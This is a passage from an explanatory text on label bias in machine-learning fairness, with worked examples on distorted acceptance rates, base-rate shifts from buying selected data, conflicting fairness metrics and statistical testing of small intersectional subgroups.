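If a classifier accepts 24 of 60 suitable women, their real acceptance rate is 0.40. If the records list only 40 of those women as suitable, including all 24 who were accepted, the measured rate is 24/40 = 0.60. If the records miss ten more of the rejected women, the measured rate rises to 24/30 = 0.80 and matches the men's, although the real rate is still 0.40.

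*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this kind of distortion the "biased ruler effect". In a test on celebrity photographs, the researchers corrupted the outlines used as labels. When they raised the level of corruption from 50 to 75 percent, the measured gap in outline quality fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. The measured gap was too large at the lower level and too small at the higher one, so no simple correction works in every case. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group affected equal opportunity considerably more than removing that group's members from the training data did, which is another reason to check labels before buying more examples.

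Later methods try to remove biased labels or model the bias. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) trains a separate classifier for each group and discards examples whose labels conflict with its confident predictions. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) also uses confident predictions to decide which examples to train on. These methods can find isolated mistakes. But if nearly all women with a certain qualification are recorded as unsuitable, a classifier trained on those records will predict the same label, so its predictions won't reveal the bias.

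*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) instead treats the fair label as unknown and models the probability that the recorded label differs from it. If a third of suitable women are recorded as unsuitable and there are no other errors, a recorded suitability rate of 40 percent among women implies a true rate of 0.40 / (2/3) = 60 percent. The user sets the error probability from knowledge of the field or estimates it from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. Such a sample is also the most direct way to check whether a purchase of data improved fairness, since the buyer can measure the fairness gap against the unbiased labels.

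### Keeping only one kind of label

As with Falcon's postponed labels, choosing examples by label distorts the base rate that the classifier learns, even when every label is correct. If a buyer keeps a share a of a group's positive examples and a share b of its negative ones, then

odds in the acquired data = odds in the population × a/b

If 40 percent of B-high applicants are suitable, the odds of suitability are 2 to 3. Keeping all the suitable applicants and half of the unsuitable ones raises the odds to 4 to 3, a base rate of 57 percent.

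In the 20-example pool, adding only B-high positives closes the demographic parity gap by making the classifier accept every B-high applicant. It previously rejected them all, so its accuracy on them falls from 60 to 40 percent. The added examples do not help it distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. If the model predicts probabilities, a buyer can restore the original base rate by dividing the predicted odds by a/b. If the gap then reopens, it had closed because the added examples distorted the base rate.

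The same purchase can correct an error if the records understate the merit of group B. Suppose 60 percent of B-high applicants are suitable, but the records miss a third of them and so show only 40 percent. Accepting everyone in this category is then right for 60 percent of them. Given a recorded share of 40 percent, accepting everyone is more accurate than rejecting everyone if the records miss more than a fifth of the suitable applicants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) supports the idea that fairness remedies can correct biased labels. It describes a lending simulation in which the classifier learned from biased labels but was scored against true outcomes. Of the remedies tested, only leaving out the protected attribute and enforcing demographic parity after training were effective. Because the bias was built into the simulation, it shows what helps when labels are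 biased but can't establish whether a particular employer's labels are biased.

The employer can find out by having careful reviewers reassess a random sample of B-high applicants recorded as unsuitable. If the positive labels are correct and more than one in six of the negative labels is wrong, then more than half of B-high applicants are actually suitable. If 30 of 100 reassessed applicants prove suitable, the 95 percent interval for the share of wrong negatives runs from 21 to 39 percent, entirely above one in six. If only five do, the records are roughly right and the purchase has made the classifier less accurate. The employer might still accept some loss of accuracy to get equal selection rates, but it should then present the result as that trade-off rather than as a better classifier.

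### Other measures and smaller groups

A purchase that closes one gap can widen another, as in the 20-example pool. Suppose new data lead the résumé-screening program to accept 12 more suitable women and 14 more unsuitable women, with no change for men. The table gives the women's rate minus the men's.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| True positive rate | −0.20 | +0.10 |
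| False positive rate | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Error rate | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Share of accepted people who are suitable | −0.06 | −0.21 |

Demographic parity now holds, and the equal opportunity gap is smaller but has reversed. An employer using the program would find that 64 percent of the accepted women were suitable, compared with 86 percent of the men. Managers might then trust its recommendations of women less. A buyer should choose the main measure before the purchase and report the others alongside it, because waiting to see which measure improved most and then choosing that one is another way of picking a lucky result.

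A smaller gap between two groups can also hide a loss for part of one group. Suppose half of the 100 women are under 40 and the program originally accepted 15 from each half. If it now accepts 46 younger women and 10 older ones, the women's overall rate matches the men's 56 percent, but the gap between older women and men has grown from 26 to 36 percentage points.

Subgroups quickly become small as attributes are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so a test set of 4,000 people has only 100 per subgroup on average. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the ordinary confidence interval only when there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the subgroup. For smaller counts they use a Bayesian interval, which doesn't depend on a large-sample approximation. They also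 calculate the smallest subgroup in which any result could count as evidence. If a classifier rejects 90 percent of people overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage, even if the classifier rejects all of them.

One proposed alternative multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the results, but Ferrara and colleagues repeat the objection that it can leave those groups unprotected. For example, a gap of 40 percentage points for a group that makes up 2 percent of the population scores 0.008, which is lower than the 0.010 for a gap of 2 percentage points in a group that makes up half the population.

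Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a classifier treats 40 subgroups fairly and each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate, on average two subgroups will appear to be treated unfairly. Tang and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/m, and flags that subgroup and all those before it. With 40 subgroups and α = 0.05, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.00125 and the second smallest with 0.0025. With this correction, a small subgroup needs an even larger gap to be flagged.

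*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that fairness measures should encourage owners to gather more data about small groups. Reporting the largest gap consistent with the data would do this. Suppose a subgroup of 20 people has an acceptance rate of 30 percent, and the measured gap between it and a large reference group is zero. The true gap could still be up to 20 points in either direction. With 500 people in the subgroup, it could be up to 4 points.
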